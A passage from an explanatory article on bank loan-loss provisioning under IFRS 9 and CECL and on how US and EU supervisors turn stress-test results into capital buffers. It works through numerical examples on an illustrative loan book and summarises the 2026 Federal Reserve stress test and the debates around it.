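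IFRS 9 does not specify how large an increase is "significant", so two banks may both apply the standard correctly and set different provisions for the same loans. Suppose the PD of 200 firms in the illustrative book doubles from 1% to 2%. A bank that treats a doubling as significant needs a lifetime provision of $4.4 million for them, while one that waits for a tripling keeps them in stage 1 and provides $1.8 million.

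As a backstop, the standard presumes a significant increase in credit risk once a payment is more than 30 days overdue, which the IASB regards as the latest point at which lifetime provisions should begin. A bank may rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that the borrower missed the payment through an administrative oversight, or that its own records link higher default risk only to delays of more than 60 days. It may not rely on overdue payments alone if it can obtain more forward-looking information without undue cost or effort. It can also assess a group of loans together, which lets it begin lifetime provisions on loans to a struggling industry before any particular firm has fallen behind.

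A bank may assume that a loan with low credit risk, such as one with an investment-grade rating, has not had a significant increase in that risk. If a loan's credit risk does increase significantly but later falls enough that the increase is no longer significant, the bank returns to a 12-month provision and records the reduction in the provision as a gain.

### Lifetime losses under CECL

FASB's standard, CECL, has no stages. From the day it makes a loan, a bank provides for the losses it expects over the loan's remaining life. Banks do not have to judge whether an increase in risk is significant, but they have to forecast several years ahead for every loan.

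According to Deloitte, an accounting firm, the estimate combines historical losses, current economic conditions and "reasonable and supportable" forecasts. FASB did not set how far ahead these forecasts must reach. For years beyond the forecasts, the bank reverts to its historical losses, without adjusting them for current economic conditions. It may do so immediately, in a straight line over some period or by another systematic method.

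The length of the forecast period can change the provision considerably. Suppose a bank expects a recession to raise the PD of the illustrative firms to 2%, against a historical average of 1%. If it can support that forecast for only one year and then reverts at once to the average, its lifetime provision is $15.6 million. If it can support the forecast for the loans' remaining life, the provision is $22.2 million. Similarly, IFRS 9 does not require detailed estimates for distant periods and lets banks extrapolate from the information they have.

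### The illustrative book under both standards

In its simplest form, the provision under either standard is again PD × LGD × EAD, which *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026) describes as the primary method for both. On the day the bank lends $1 billion to the 1,000 firms, all the loans are in stage 1 under IFRS 9, and the provision is $4.5 million. Under CECL, the bank counts defaults over the average maturity of 2.5 years. About 2.5% of the firms fail in that time, and the provision is:

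0.0248 × $1 billion × 0.45 = $11.2 million

This leaves out discounting and assumes that no firm repays early. Discounting at 6% would lower the CECL figure to about $10.4 million.

Suppose that 200 of the firms run into difficulty soon afterwards. Their PD rises to 3%, and the bank moves them to stage 2. About 7.3% of them will default over 2.5 years, so the bank needs a provision of $6.6 million for them. The other 800 remain in stage 1, with a provision of $3.6 million.

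| | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 firms have a PD of 1% | $4.5 million | $11.2 million |
| The PD of 200 firms rises to 3% | $10.2 million | $15.5 million |

The IFRS 9 provision more than doubles, although four fifths of the firms are as healthy as before. Of the $5.7 million increase, $1.8 million reflects the higher PD over the next year, and $3.9 million comes from extending the horizon from one year to the life of the loans. The CECL provision rises less, by a little over $4 million, because it already included the later years. An IFRS 9 bank therefore starts with a smaller provision and faces a larger charge to profit when its borrowers weaken. This can happen to many banks at once, as it did in the 2020 pandemic.

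According to the BIS article, Barclays estimated before IFRS 9 took effect that the standard would raise a typical bank's provisions by about a third, mostly because of lifetime losses on stage 2 loans. The estimate was based on the disclosures of 28 large European banks. A European Banking Authority (EBA) survey of more than 50 institutions, also conducted before the standard took effect, put the expected average increase at 18% and the expected fall in CET1 ratios at 0.59 percentage points.

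### The dispute over day-one provisions

Banks charge for expected loss in the interest rate, so a provision on the first day arguably counts the same loss twice. The BIS article cites Borio and Lowe's 2001 observation that a bank whose lending rates accurately reflected credit risk would have no reason to provide for expected losses when it made a loan. If the bank in the example has priced its loans fairly, they are worth the $1 billion it lent. But after a CECL provision, its balance sheet shows them at $988.8 million, and it reports an $11.2 million loss on business that it expects to be profitable. On this view, a provision is appropriate only if the loans become riskier later.

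The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that earlier recognition reflects the economics better because the interest rate already includes the expected losses. Under the old rule, a bank recorded the extra interest as profit in the early years and the losses later, so a growing bank looked more profitable than it was. Banks record the same total losses over the life of the loans under either rule, but at different times.

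This is a good argument for building up provisions as the interest comes in, but it does not justify providing for the lifetime loss on day one. The IASB proposed a gradual method in 2009 but abandoned it because it was too difficult to operate. The 12-month provision in stage 1 is a rough substitute that produces a smaller day-one loss than a lifetime provision would.

The BIS article gives two prudential reasons for setting aside larger provisions at the start. Loan prices may not reflect the risk, especially when competition is strong or investors are overconfident. Provisions also use up some of a bank's capital as soon as it makes a loan, which discourages careless lending in good times, when most banks have capital to spare. Both reasons concern how banks behave and have little to do with what a fairly priced loan is worth. However, the article notes a concern that allowing more judgement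 in provisions could let banks use them to smooth their earnings.

FASB has since accepted the double-counting objection for some purchased loans. On 12 November 2025 it issued an amendment in response to complaints about what Simpson and Shelly (2025), in *Goodbye Double Count*, call the "Day 1 double count". Suppose a bank pays $980 million for loans with a face value of $1 billion, and $11.2 million of the discount reflects expected defaults. Under the original rule, unless the loans had already deteriorated, the bank recorded them at $980 million and then deducted a further $11.2 million as an expense, even though the price already reflected those defaults.

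Under the amendment, the buyer adds the $11.2 million provision to the purchase price and records a gross amount of $991.2 million. Subtracting the provision leaves the loans at the $980 million it paid, so it reports no loss. It records $11.2 million less interest income over the life of the loans, because it no longer treats that part of the discount as interest.

The amendment covers "seasoned" loans, excluding credit cards. According to RSM, an accounting firm, these are loans that a company acquires by taking over another business, or buys at least 90 days after they were made, having had no part in making them. The amendment applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, though companies may adopt it earlier (EY (2025)). Loans that a bank makes itself still require a full lifetime provision on the first day. A fairly priced new loan raises the same double-counting problem,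 but it is harder to see because the bank pays face value and no discount appears.

FASB's other 2025 amendment, issued in July, simplifies loss estimates for customers' unpaid bills and similar short-term claims. Wolf & Company's *FASB Simplifies Credit Loss Estimates With ASU 2025-05* notes that the amendment does not apply to loans, so it would not change the figures for the illustrative book.

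### How accounting losses differ from Basel expected loss

The 12-month IFRS 9 provision on the illustrative book equals its Basel expected loss only because the example uses the same PD and LGD for both. Banks often start from their regulatory models when they estimate provisions and then have to adjust the inputs, as the BIS article explains.

| | Basel expected loss | IFRS 9 provision | CECL provision |
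|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One year | One year in stage 1, lifetime in stages 2 and 3 | Lifetime |
| Cycle adjustment | PD may be an average over good and bad years | PD reflects current and forecast conditions | PD reflects current and forecast conditions, then historical experience |
| LGD | Downturn conditions | Expected conditions | Expected conditions |
| Purpose | To check whether provisions are large enough for capital rules | To report the value of loans to investors | To report the value of loans to investors |

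The cycle adjustment can make the provision lower or higher than Basel expected loss. Suppose the long-run average PD of the illustrative firms is 1%, but the bank expects only 0.6% to default in the coming year because the economy is booming. The stage 1 provision falls to $2.7 million while Basel expected loss stays at $4.5 million, and the bank must deduct the $1.8 million shortfall from CET1. If the bank instead expects a recession year with a PD of 2%, the provision rises to $9 million even if every loan remains in stage 1. The provision then exceeds Basel expected loss by $4.5 million, all of which may count as Tier 2 capital because it is below the book's limit of about $5.5 million.

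Basel's use of downturn LGD can make its expected loss higher than the accounting provision. A bank with an average LGD of 40% and a downturn LGD of 45% would have a stage 1 provision of $4 million in an average year, below its Basel expected loss. The Basel figure assumes lower recoveries, while the accounting figure may cover more years and changes faster when new information arrives, so neither can safely replace the other.

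### An average over scenarios

IFRS 9 requires an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate based on a range of possible outcomes. The IASB's application guidance states that the purpose is "neither to estimate a worst-case scenario nor to estimate the best-case scenario". It also rules out using the most likely outcome. For each of the illustrative loans, the firm will most likely repay in full, but the bank must still provide $4,500.

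Banks do not always need to model separate scenarios, because the guidance allows them to use the average loss of a large group of similar loans if that is a reasonable estimate of the probability-weighted loss. But loan losses depend on the economy, so banks commonly forecast several economic paths, calculate the loss in each and weight the results.

The following example gives the illustrative firms a PD of 1% only in the central scenario. All the loans are in stage 1.

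| Scenario | Weight | Unemployment | PD | LGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn | 25% | 4% | 0.6% | 40% | $2.4 million |
| Central | 50% | 6% | 1.0% | 45% | $4.5 million |
| Downturn | 25% | 8% | 2.6% | 55% | $14.3 million |

Average unemployment is 6%, the same as in the central scenario. A bank that calculated the loss only for this average economy would provide $4.5 million, but the weighted average of the three losses is $6.4 million. The weighted average is higher because the downturn adds far more to losses than the upturn removes, even though unemployment moves by two points in each.

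Averaging the inputs separately does not fully solve the problem. The average PD of 1.3% and average LGD of 46.25% give a loss of $6.0 million, which is $0.4 million too low because defaults are most common in the scenario with the poorest recoveries. Lavrod's *IFRS 9 ECL Scenario weighting* gives an example from Sweden's recent inflation, when higher living costs made it harder for households to pay and higher funding costs squeezed debt-collection companies.

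The IASB staff's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment* records that many respondents, including bank supervisors and accounting firms, also thought a single scenario would not typically be appropriate where losses rise disproportionately in bad conditions. A summary by EFRAG (2024), the body that advises the European Commission on accounting standards, reports a supervisor's observation that banks using several scenarios still differ in how they capture economic uncertainty.

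The provision depends on the weights as much as on the scenarios. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the upturn to the downturn would raise it by $1.2 million, or nearly a fifth. It is hard to tell afterwards whether 25% or 35% was the right weight, because the economy follows only one path. A bank that wants a lower provision can choose a milder downturn or give it less weight, and auditors may find either choice hard to disprove.

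Supervisors could use the same downturn in a stress test, where they would ask whether the bank had enough capital to survive the full $14.3 million loss. A provision includes only a quarter of that loss. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes this division in consumer lending, where provisions use forward-looking scenarios and supervisors' stress tests run credit models under prescribed adverse scenarios.

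### Overlays for novel risks

Models are fitted to past defaults, so they are of little use for events with no close precedent. For such events, managers adjust the model's provision with overlays, also known as post-model adjustments. For example, a bank may add an overlay for the firms it considers most exposed to a war, an energy shortage or a break in supply chains.

In a May 2023 blog post, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported that overlays had become prominent but that a significant minority of banks did not capture emerging risks at all. Some of the banks that did capture them could not quantify them robustly. Other banks claimed that their existing IFRS 9 models already covered these risks. The ECB rejected this claim because those models dated from before 2018 and could not distinguish how a new shock would affect different industries.

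The ECB repeated the review in 2024 with the same banks and published the results in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). KPMG (2024), a consultancy, concluded from the results that banks had made progress in some areas but that many still made too little extra provision for novel risks, or none. According to a summary by Management Solutions, another consultancy, the EBA's second monitoring report on IFRS 9 found that banks used overlays extensively but made too little use of collective assessments to move loans to stage 2. Loans to a threatened industry may therefore stay in stage 1 until individual firms show signs of trouble.

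*Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy d-fine, lists ways for banks to bring a novel risk into the estimate: additional scenarios with their own weights, higher PDs for certain industries and a collective move to stage 2. Suppose 100 of the illustrative firms depend on imported parts, and the bank fears a trade blockade that would raise their PD from 1% to 8% for a year. The blockade would add $3.2 million to the bank's expected losses on these firms. If the bank gives it a 10% chance, the right overlay is about $0.3 million. If the bank also decides that the firms' risk has increased significantly and moves them to stage 2, the addition is about $1 million.

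A bank that added the full $3.2 million would be reporting a stress loss as though it were an average. If it added nothing because it had no data, it would in effect be forecasting a zero probability of a blockade, which is probably a worse forecast. The 10% is a judgement, and no record of past blockades is likely to be long enough to confirm it.

Regulators worry about how banks exercise this judgement, which brings back some of the scope for smoothing profits that the incurred-loss rule restricted. According to d-fine, the ECB has made novel risks in provisioning a supervisory priority for 2026–2028 and has said it will use its full legal powers to enforce its expectations. A column published by GARP, an association of risk managers, disputes the idea that overlays lend themselves to earnings manipulation and calls the ECB's tone alarmist, on the grounds that adapting to new risks has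 always been part of a risk manager's work.

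## How the US stress capital buffer turns a scenario loss into payout limits

The US stress test counts the full loss a bank would take in one severe recession, which a loan provision does not. The Federal Reserve uses the result to set a large bank's stress capital buffer (SCB), the capital it needs before it can pay dividends freely.

The stress test began as an emergency measure in 2009, when investors did not believe what banks said about their mortgage losses. US authorities estimated what 19 large financial institutions would lose in a deeper recession than forecasters expected. Ten of them had to raise a combined $75 billion, and nine found private funding within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) by Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, who was at the Treasury at the time.

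Congress made the test a regular requirement in 2010. For the next decade the Federal Reserve used it to review banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks, and could object to a plan if it found the projected numbers too weak or the bank's planning inadequate. In 2020 it replaced this pass-or-fail review with the SCB, which sets each bank's requirement in proportion to its projected loss. The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The larger ones take it every year, and the smallest generally every other year.

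### The severely adverse scenario

The Federal Reserve's scenario consists of paths for 28 economic and financial variables. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how its Board builds these paths. The Board first sets the path of unemployment, then chooses values for output, incomes and other measures that are broadly consistent with it, because these measures have tended to move with unemployment in US recessions since the Second World War. It may also add features for risks that look unusually high at the time.

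In the stress scenario, unemployment normally has to peak at 10% or more, so it must rise by at least six points if it starts at 4% but only four if it starts at 6%. A second formula links the fall in house prices to how high they stand relative to household income. Both formulas make scenarios harsher in good times. Barr's reason is that borrowers then look safer than they are, so models fitted to recent data could badly underestimate defaults in a downturn.

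Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates and other market prices. The Board applies it to the positions a bank held on a single day and records the whole loss in the first quarter of the scenario. For banks with large trading or custody businesses, the Board also assumes the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most after the shock. Eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, faced both in 2026.

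### Nine quarters of losses and revenue

The Federal Reserve projects each bank's results over nine quarters with 21 models of its own. Banks supply data on their loans and trading positions, but the Board does not rely on their loss forecasts. Under the IRB approach, by contrast, a bank's own PD estimate is a direct input to its capital requirement.

For most types of loan, the Board calculates each quarter's loss as PD × LGD × EAD. This is the expected-loss formula, except that the PD, and for some loans the LGD, depend on the scenario. A stress loss is therefore also an average loss, the one the models predict if the scenario occurs.

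The Board projects the bank's income from interest and fees, subtracts its running costs and uses the remainder to offset its losses. It also assumes that the bank keeps its loans and other assets at their current level, so a bank cannot improve its capital ratio by refusing to lend in a recession. RWA, which the Board takes from the standardised approach, stay almost constant, so nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from a fall in capital.

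Suppose the firms in the illustrative book default at a rate of 4% a year for nine quarters, and the bank loses 55% of what each defaulting firm owes. About 88 of the 1,000 firms fail, and the bank loses about $48 million before counting revenue. In nine ordinary quarters it would lose about $10 million.

The IRB formula gives a one-year, 1-in-1,000 loss of $63.1 million on the same book, so the invented scenario is considerably milder. In the Basel Committee's model, a default rate of 4% or more occurs in about one year in 23. Two such years in a row would be rarer, but a one-year model gives no estimate of how much rarer.

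### From the projection to the buffer

The Federal Reserve calculates a bank's buffer from three figures:

SCB = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned common dividends as a share of RWA

If the result is below 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%.

If a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 12.0% to a low of 9.2% in the stress scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6% of RWA over the next year, its buffer is 12.0% − 9.2% + 0.6% = 3.4%. A recovery to 11% by the ninth quarter would not change the buffer, because the calculation uses the lowest ratio. The dividends are added separately because the projection assumes the bank pays none to ordinary shareholders.

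Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a CET1 requirement of 7.9%. The largest banks need more because they also face a surcharge for their importance to the financial system. A bank with exactly 7.9% could lose 2.8 points in the scenario and 0.6 points to a year of planned dividends, and still have the 4.5% minimum at its lowest point. The bank in the example has 12.0%, so it can lose 4.1 points before the buffer restricts its payouts.

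Because of the floor, small losses do not change the buffer. If the bank's ratio had fallen by only one point, the formula would give 1.6%, but its buffer would still be 2.5%.

### Limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses

For these banks the SCB takes the place of the fixed 2.5% capital conservation buffer. The limits on payouts work in the same way, with four steps that each cover a quarter of the buffer. A larger SCB therefore makes every limit start at a higher capital ratio:

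| Most the bank may pay out, as a share of recent profits | CET1 ratio with a 3.4% buffer | CET1 ratio with a 2.5% buffer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Above 7.9% | Above 7.0% |
| 60% | Above 7.05%, up to 7.9% | Above 6.375%, up to 7.0% |
| 40% | Above 6.2%, up to 7.05% | Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% |
| 20% | Above 5.35%, up to 6.2% | Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% |
| Nothing | 5.35% or less | 5.125% or less |

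The limit on bonuses applies only to discretionary payments to senior executives. Recent profits are broadly those of the past four quarters.

Suppose the bank's CET1 ratio has dropped to 7.5% after a year in which it earned $200 million, and that it had planned $100 million of dividends and $90 million of buybacks. With the 3.4% buffer it may pay out at most $120 million, so it has to cut $70 million from its plans. With a 2.5% buffer it could pay out the full $190 million. To avoid such cuts, which investors would read as a sign of trouble, banks usually keep extra capital above the requirement, called a management buffer.

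The limits depend only on the bank's actual capital ratio, so a poor test result does not stop a well-capitalised bank from paying dividends. During the 2020 pandemic the Federal Reserve imposed separate caps on payouts.

### Loan allowances inside the test

The timing of provisions affects the buffer because it helps determine how low the capital ratio falls before revenue catches up. In the test, a bank's provisions for a quarter equal that quarter's loan losses plus the amount needed to bring its allowance up to the next four quarters of expected losses. The calculation starts from the bank's actual allowance.

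The following table applies this rule to the illustrative book under the invented scenario. The bank starts with a CECL allowance of $11.2 million and earns $10 million a year before provisions. To keep the example simple, it makes no new loans. Defaults return to normal after the ninth quarter.

| End of quarter | Loan losses so far | Allowance for the next four quarters | Provisions so far | Revenue so far | Net loss before tax |
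|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.6 million | $21.8 million | $16.2 million | $2.5 million | $13.7 million |
| 5 | $27.4 million | $20.9 million | $37.1 million | $12.5 million | $24.6 million |
| 9 | $48.3 million | $1.0 million | $38.1 million | $22.5 million | $15.6 million |

The low point comes in the fifth quarter. By then the allowance covers all the remaining bad quarters, and after that revenue exceeds new provisions. Under the standardised approach the book has RWA of $1 billion, so the $24.6 million loss is about 2.5% of RWA before tax, or 1.9% if the bank can deduct it at a 21% tax rate. With planned dividends of 0.4%, the formula gives 2.3%, which the floor raises to a buffer of 2.5%.

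CECL requires banks' actual accounts to cover lifetime losses. If the bank applied CECL and foresaw the entire scenario in the first quarter, it would make all $38.1 million of provisions at once, when it had earned only $2.5 million. The net loss would reach $35.6 million, or 2.8% of RWA after tax, and the buffer would be 3.2%. Total provisions after nine quarters would be the same under both methods.

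The Board considered CECL in its 2025 proposal and decided against adopting it for now. It argued that the four-quarter method already looks ahead and needs fewer assumptions. It also found that its projected provisions, totalled across all banks, were similar to those that banks using CECL had projected themselves. Similar totals can still produce different buffers, because the buffer depends on the lowest point of the capital ratio, which depends partly on when provisions are taken.

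Barr (2025), dissenting from the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, said that omitting CECL was inconsistent with the Board's commitments to follow US accounting rules and make conservative assumptions. He also said that it resulted in much lower capital. The effect in the illustrative book is in the same direction but probably too large, because a real bank would not foresee a whole recession in its first quarter.

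### The 2026 test

The scenario for 2026 was harsher than the previous year's for corporate bonds, commercial property and shares, and milder for output and house prices:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Output, peak to trough | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
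| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Yield on ten-year government bonds | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | Up 3.9 points to 5.0% | Up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Under these conditions the Federal Reserve projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed roughly $200 billion of this to credit cards, $160 billion to business loans and $75 billion to loans on commercial property. The banks' aggregate CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% at the end of 2025 to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the projection and recovered to 12.7% by the ninth, so revenue and other gains offset almost all of the losses over the whole period. No bank came within two percentage points of the 4.5% minimum, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*, and the fall of 1.6 points was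 the smallest since the 2020 reform.

Three changes since 2025 mattered most. Banks' loans had grown by around 10%, mainly in credit cards and lending to businesses, and the harsher paths for corporate bonds and commercial property raised the loss on each loan. Interest rates fell less than in the 2025 scenario, so banks made smaller gains on the bonds they held. But the higher rates also increased what banks earned on loans, which more than offset the first two changes. A scenario can therefore become harsher for borrowers and still reduce banks' capital by less. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the comparison with 2025 is only approximate, because 22 banks took part that year.

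Barr voted against the 2026 scenarios in February. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he objected that several model changes made the test less severe and that others, which would have kept it realistic, were missing. The Federal Reserve described the changes it made as limited adjustments, already applied in 2025, to items such as one-off expenses and certain hedges. If so, they may have made both tests easier, but they do not explain why capital fell less in 2026.

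### Frozen buffers

The 2026 test did not change any bank's buffer. On 4 February 2026 the Board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it will be able to calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments. The requirements in force are those that the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists for 33 banks, the 32 in the test and DWS USA:

| Buffer | Number of banks | Examples |
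|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (the floor) | 14 | JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo |
| 2.6% to 3.6% | 9 | U.S. Bancorp (2.6%), Goldman Sachs (3.4%), Citigroup (3.6%) |
| 4.3% to 5.3% | 9 | Morgan Stanley (4.3%), Capital One (4.5%), UBS Americas (5.2%) |
| 11.5% | 1 | DB USA, part of Deutsche Bank |

Two of the 14 banks at the floor, First Citizens and Synchrony, are there only because they have not yet received a buffer based on a test. For the other 12, the projected fall in capital plus a year's dividends was at most about 2.5%, so a somewhat better or worse result would not have changed their requirement.

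DB USA's buffer brings its CET1 requirement to 16.0%. JPMorgan Chase's requirement is 11.5% even though its buffer is at the floor, because its surcharge for systemic importance is 4.5%.

Most of these buffers come from the 2025 test. Eight banks did not take part that year and still have buffers from the 2024 test, which used their end-of-2023 balance sheets. Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, defended the freeze as a chance to correct any deficiencies in the models before they affect requirements again. Barr dissented because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks.

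New buffers would have come from models that the Board was already planning to revise, but the old ones don't reflect two or more years of changes in what banks own. Even with the buffers frozen, large banks returned a record amount to shareholders through dividends and buybacks after the 2026 test, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

### Whether the buffer counts the same losses twice

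Before 2020, as Barr recounts in his speech, large banks complained that the stress-test requirement was added on top of the ordinary capital rules. A modified form of the complaint remains. Risk weights under the IRB approach already allow for an extremely bad year, and on the illustrative book they require $73.9 million of capital. The stress test applies a recession scenario to the same 1,000 firms and requires more capital against their defaults. On this view, a bank with enough capital for the worst year in a thousand also has enough for a milder recession, so the buffer makes loans more expensive without covering any new risk.

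The main reply is that the buffer is capital a bank can lose in a recession, while the minimum is what it must still have afterwards, because few people will lend to a bank whose capital has just run out. If the illustrative bank had only $73.9 million in capital and lost $48 million, it would be solvent but far below its minimum, and supervisors would have to intervene mid-recession. The Board projects nine quarters partly to ensure that banks can keep lending throughout a long downturn.

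The double-counting objection is also weaker for the US rules than for the Basel framework. The SCB uses the standardised approach, which does not calculate a 1-in-1,000 loss. The SCB also replaced the fixed 2.5% buffer, so a bank at the SCB's 2.5% floor has the same buffer as before.

The formula also generally prevents higher risk weights from raising the buffer in dollars, though they do raise the minimum. Suppose the illustrative bank's projected loss is $28 million after tax and its planned dividends are $4 million. With RWA of $1 billion, its SCB is 3.2%, or $32 million. If new rules raised RWA to $1.2 billion, the SCB would fall to about 2.7% but remain $32 million, while the 4.5% minimum would rise from $45 million to $54 million. Both amounts rise only for banks at the floor, whose buffer is fixed at 2.5% of RWA.

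Overlap is most plausible in trading, where the ordinary market-risk capital rules and the global market shock both deal with sudden losses on the same positions. Barr, who defends the tests, has suggested that a requirement linked to the risks in banks' trading books could replace much of the capital that would be lost if the Federal Reserve stopped using the test to set buffers. If so, the two requirements must cover some of the same risk. Overlap alone does not mean that the total is too high, since the right total depends on how often society is willing to see large banks fail.

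### The rules of 30 September 2026

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios and let the public comment before using them. The Board announced that month that it would do so. In 2025 it proposed the details, along with a plan to average test results over two years. On 30 September 2026 it adopted both sets of changes in two final rules, saying they would make the test more transparent and capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). The vote was 6–1, with Barr opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

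Under the first rule, the Board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. The rule also sets the models for 2027 and revises the calendar and the framework for designing scenarios, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Board will use whichever causes the bank the larger loss. A bank would therefore gain nothing by arranging its positions to do well in one shock if it did badly in the other.

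The second rule bases the buffer on the average of a bank's two most recent annual results, if the bank took part in both years. Averaging begins in 2028 so that both results come from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

With two-year averaging, if a bank's results in three successive years were 3.4%, 2.6% and 3.4%, its buffer would stay at 3.0% instead of falling by 0.8 points and then rising by the same amount. The Board expects the rules together to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would achieve this if results varied randomly around a stable level.

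But the buffer is slow to reflect real changes in a bank's risk. If a bank took on riskier loans and its result rose from 2.6% to 3.8% and stayed there, its buffer would be 3.2% in the first year and 3.8% only in the second. The buffer also takes longer to fall when a bank has become safer.

### The dispute over disclosure

The Board justifies publishing its stress-test models on grounds of fairness and accountability. A stress-test result can raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, and until now the bank could not fully check the calculation. In its 2025 proposal the Board argued that publishing the models would let academics, analysts and banks find mistakes in them. Banks would also know in advance how a new line of business would affect their buffers, and could plan their lending accordingly. The Board expects no material effect on the total capital that banks must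 have. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which represent banks, welcomed the rules.

In his 2025 speech Barr objected that publishing the models, which critics call transparency, amounts to handing out the questions before the exam. His main worry is that banks will use the published models to reduce their requirements without reducing their risks. Suppose the Board's model assigned a default rate of 4% a year to a category of firms, and a bank could tell which of those firms had a rate of 6%. It could lend to those firms at higher interest rates. In the scenario it would lose about $71 million, but the test would project $48 million, so the buffer would not rise. The standardised risk weights create the same incentive, and the stress test was supposed to capture the risks they leave out.

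Barr recounts that in the late 2010s some banks did something similar by buying short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the test scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

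This is the best evidence in the dispute, because it describes what banks did. But the Board published only limited information about its models at the time, so secrecy does not prevent gaming either. The public outline of the scenario, a deep recession with high unemployment, was enough for them to do it. Detailed models should make it easier to find loans whose risk the test underestimates, though nobody knows by how much. According to Barr's 2025 dissent, the Board acknowledges in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not estimate the effect on capital.

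Barr also expects the comments to act as a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate their losses. Annual consultation could also slow the Board's response when banks develop new products. Barr cites the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic and missed growing risks before the 2008 crisis. He adds that if banks plan around the Federal Reserve's models, they may neglect their own risk management and crowd into the same assets, where the models project small losses. The new process has not run for long enough to test these predictions. The Board could offset the banks' one-sided comments by inviting comments from people with no stake in lower requirements, but few outsiders have as much reason as banks to study the models.

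One of Barr's objections is that, by his calculation, the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. For a bank well above the floor, that would reduce the buffer by about one point. The Board expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of the difference. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the model depends partly on banks' own estimates of their fee income and expenses, and banks have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. On the day it adopted the final rules, the Board asked for comments on an improved model of this kind of income, so part of the calculation was still unsettled.

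The stress test is one of several capital rules under revision. In a 2026 speech republished by the BIS, Barr estimated that the recent proposals together would reduce required capital for the eight largest US banks by 6%.

Some critics want to stop using the test to set capital. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, considers it an increasingly empty exercise for that purpose but would keep it as a flexible way for supervisors to look for weaknesses. Under Barr's similar alternative, the Federal Reserve would set buffers by regulation, at 2.5% for most banks, with an additional requirement for large trading books. It would still publish each bank's test results but would no longer have a legal reason to publish the models for comment, and it could run several scenarios a year.

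Barr admits that uniform buffers would fit individual banks less well. A flat 2.5% buffer would cut DB USA's CET1 requirement from 16% to 7%. He proposes that the Board set a requirement for a single bank in exceptional cases. The results would depend heavily on how readily the Board used this power.

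## How European supervisors separate binding requirements from stress-test guidance

The EU's 2.5% capital conservation buffer is already a uniform buffer of the kind Barr proposes for the United States. Supervisors then add two amounts that vary by bank, a binding requirement for risks that the minimum doesn't cover and non-binding guidance based on the stress test. They set both in a yearly assessment called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which the ECB carries out for the banks it supervises.

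### A requirement and an expectation

Article 104a of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law on bank supervision, requires supervisors to impose a Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) on a bank if the ordinary minimum does not sufficiently cover its risks, and to explain the decision to the bank in writing. An EBA table, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Key features and differences between P2R and P2G* (2022), lists four problems that the requirement is meant to address: 12-month unexpected losses not covered by the minimum, 12-month expected losses not fully covered by provisions, models that underestimate risk, and weak governance.

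In the illustrative loan book, if the bank lent the $1 billion to only ten firms, the supervisor could use P2R to cover the concentration that the IRB formula ignores. If a bank on the standardised approach had provisions of $3 million against an expected loss of $4.5 million, the supervisor could add the missing $1.5 million, or 0.15% of RWA, to its P2R. Nine euro area banks have a similar add-on for 2026 because they had provided too little for loans already in trouble. These add-ons range from 0.03% to 0.18% of RWA, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025).

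Article 104b, *Guidance on additional own funds*, covers stress losses. A bank must have enough capital to absorb potential losses in stress scenarios, including scenarios set by supervisors. The supervisor decides how much capital the bank should have in total, and Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) is the part above the minimum, P2R and the buffers. Where P2R already covers a risk, P2G may address only the aspects that P2R leaves out.

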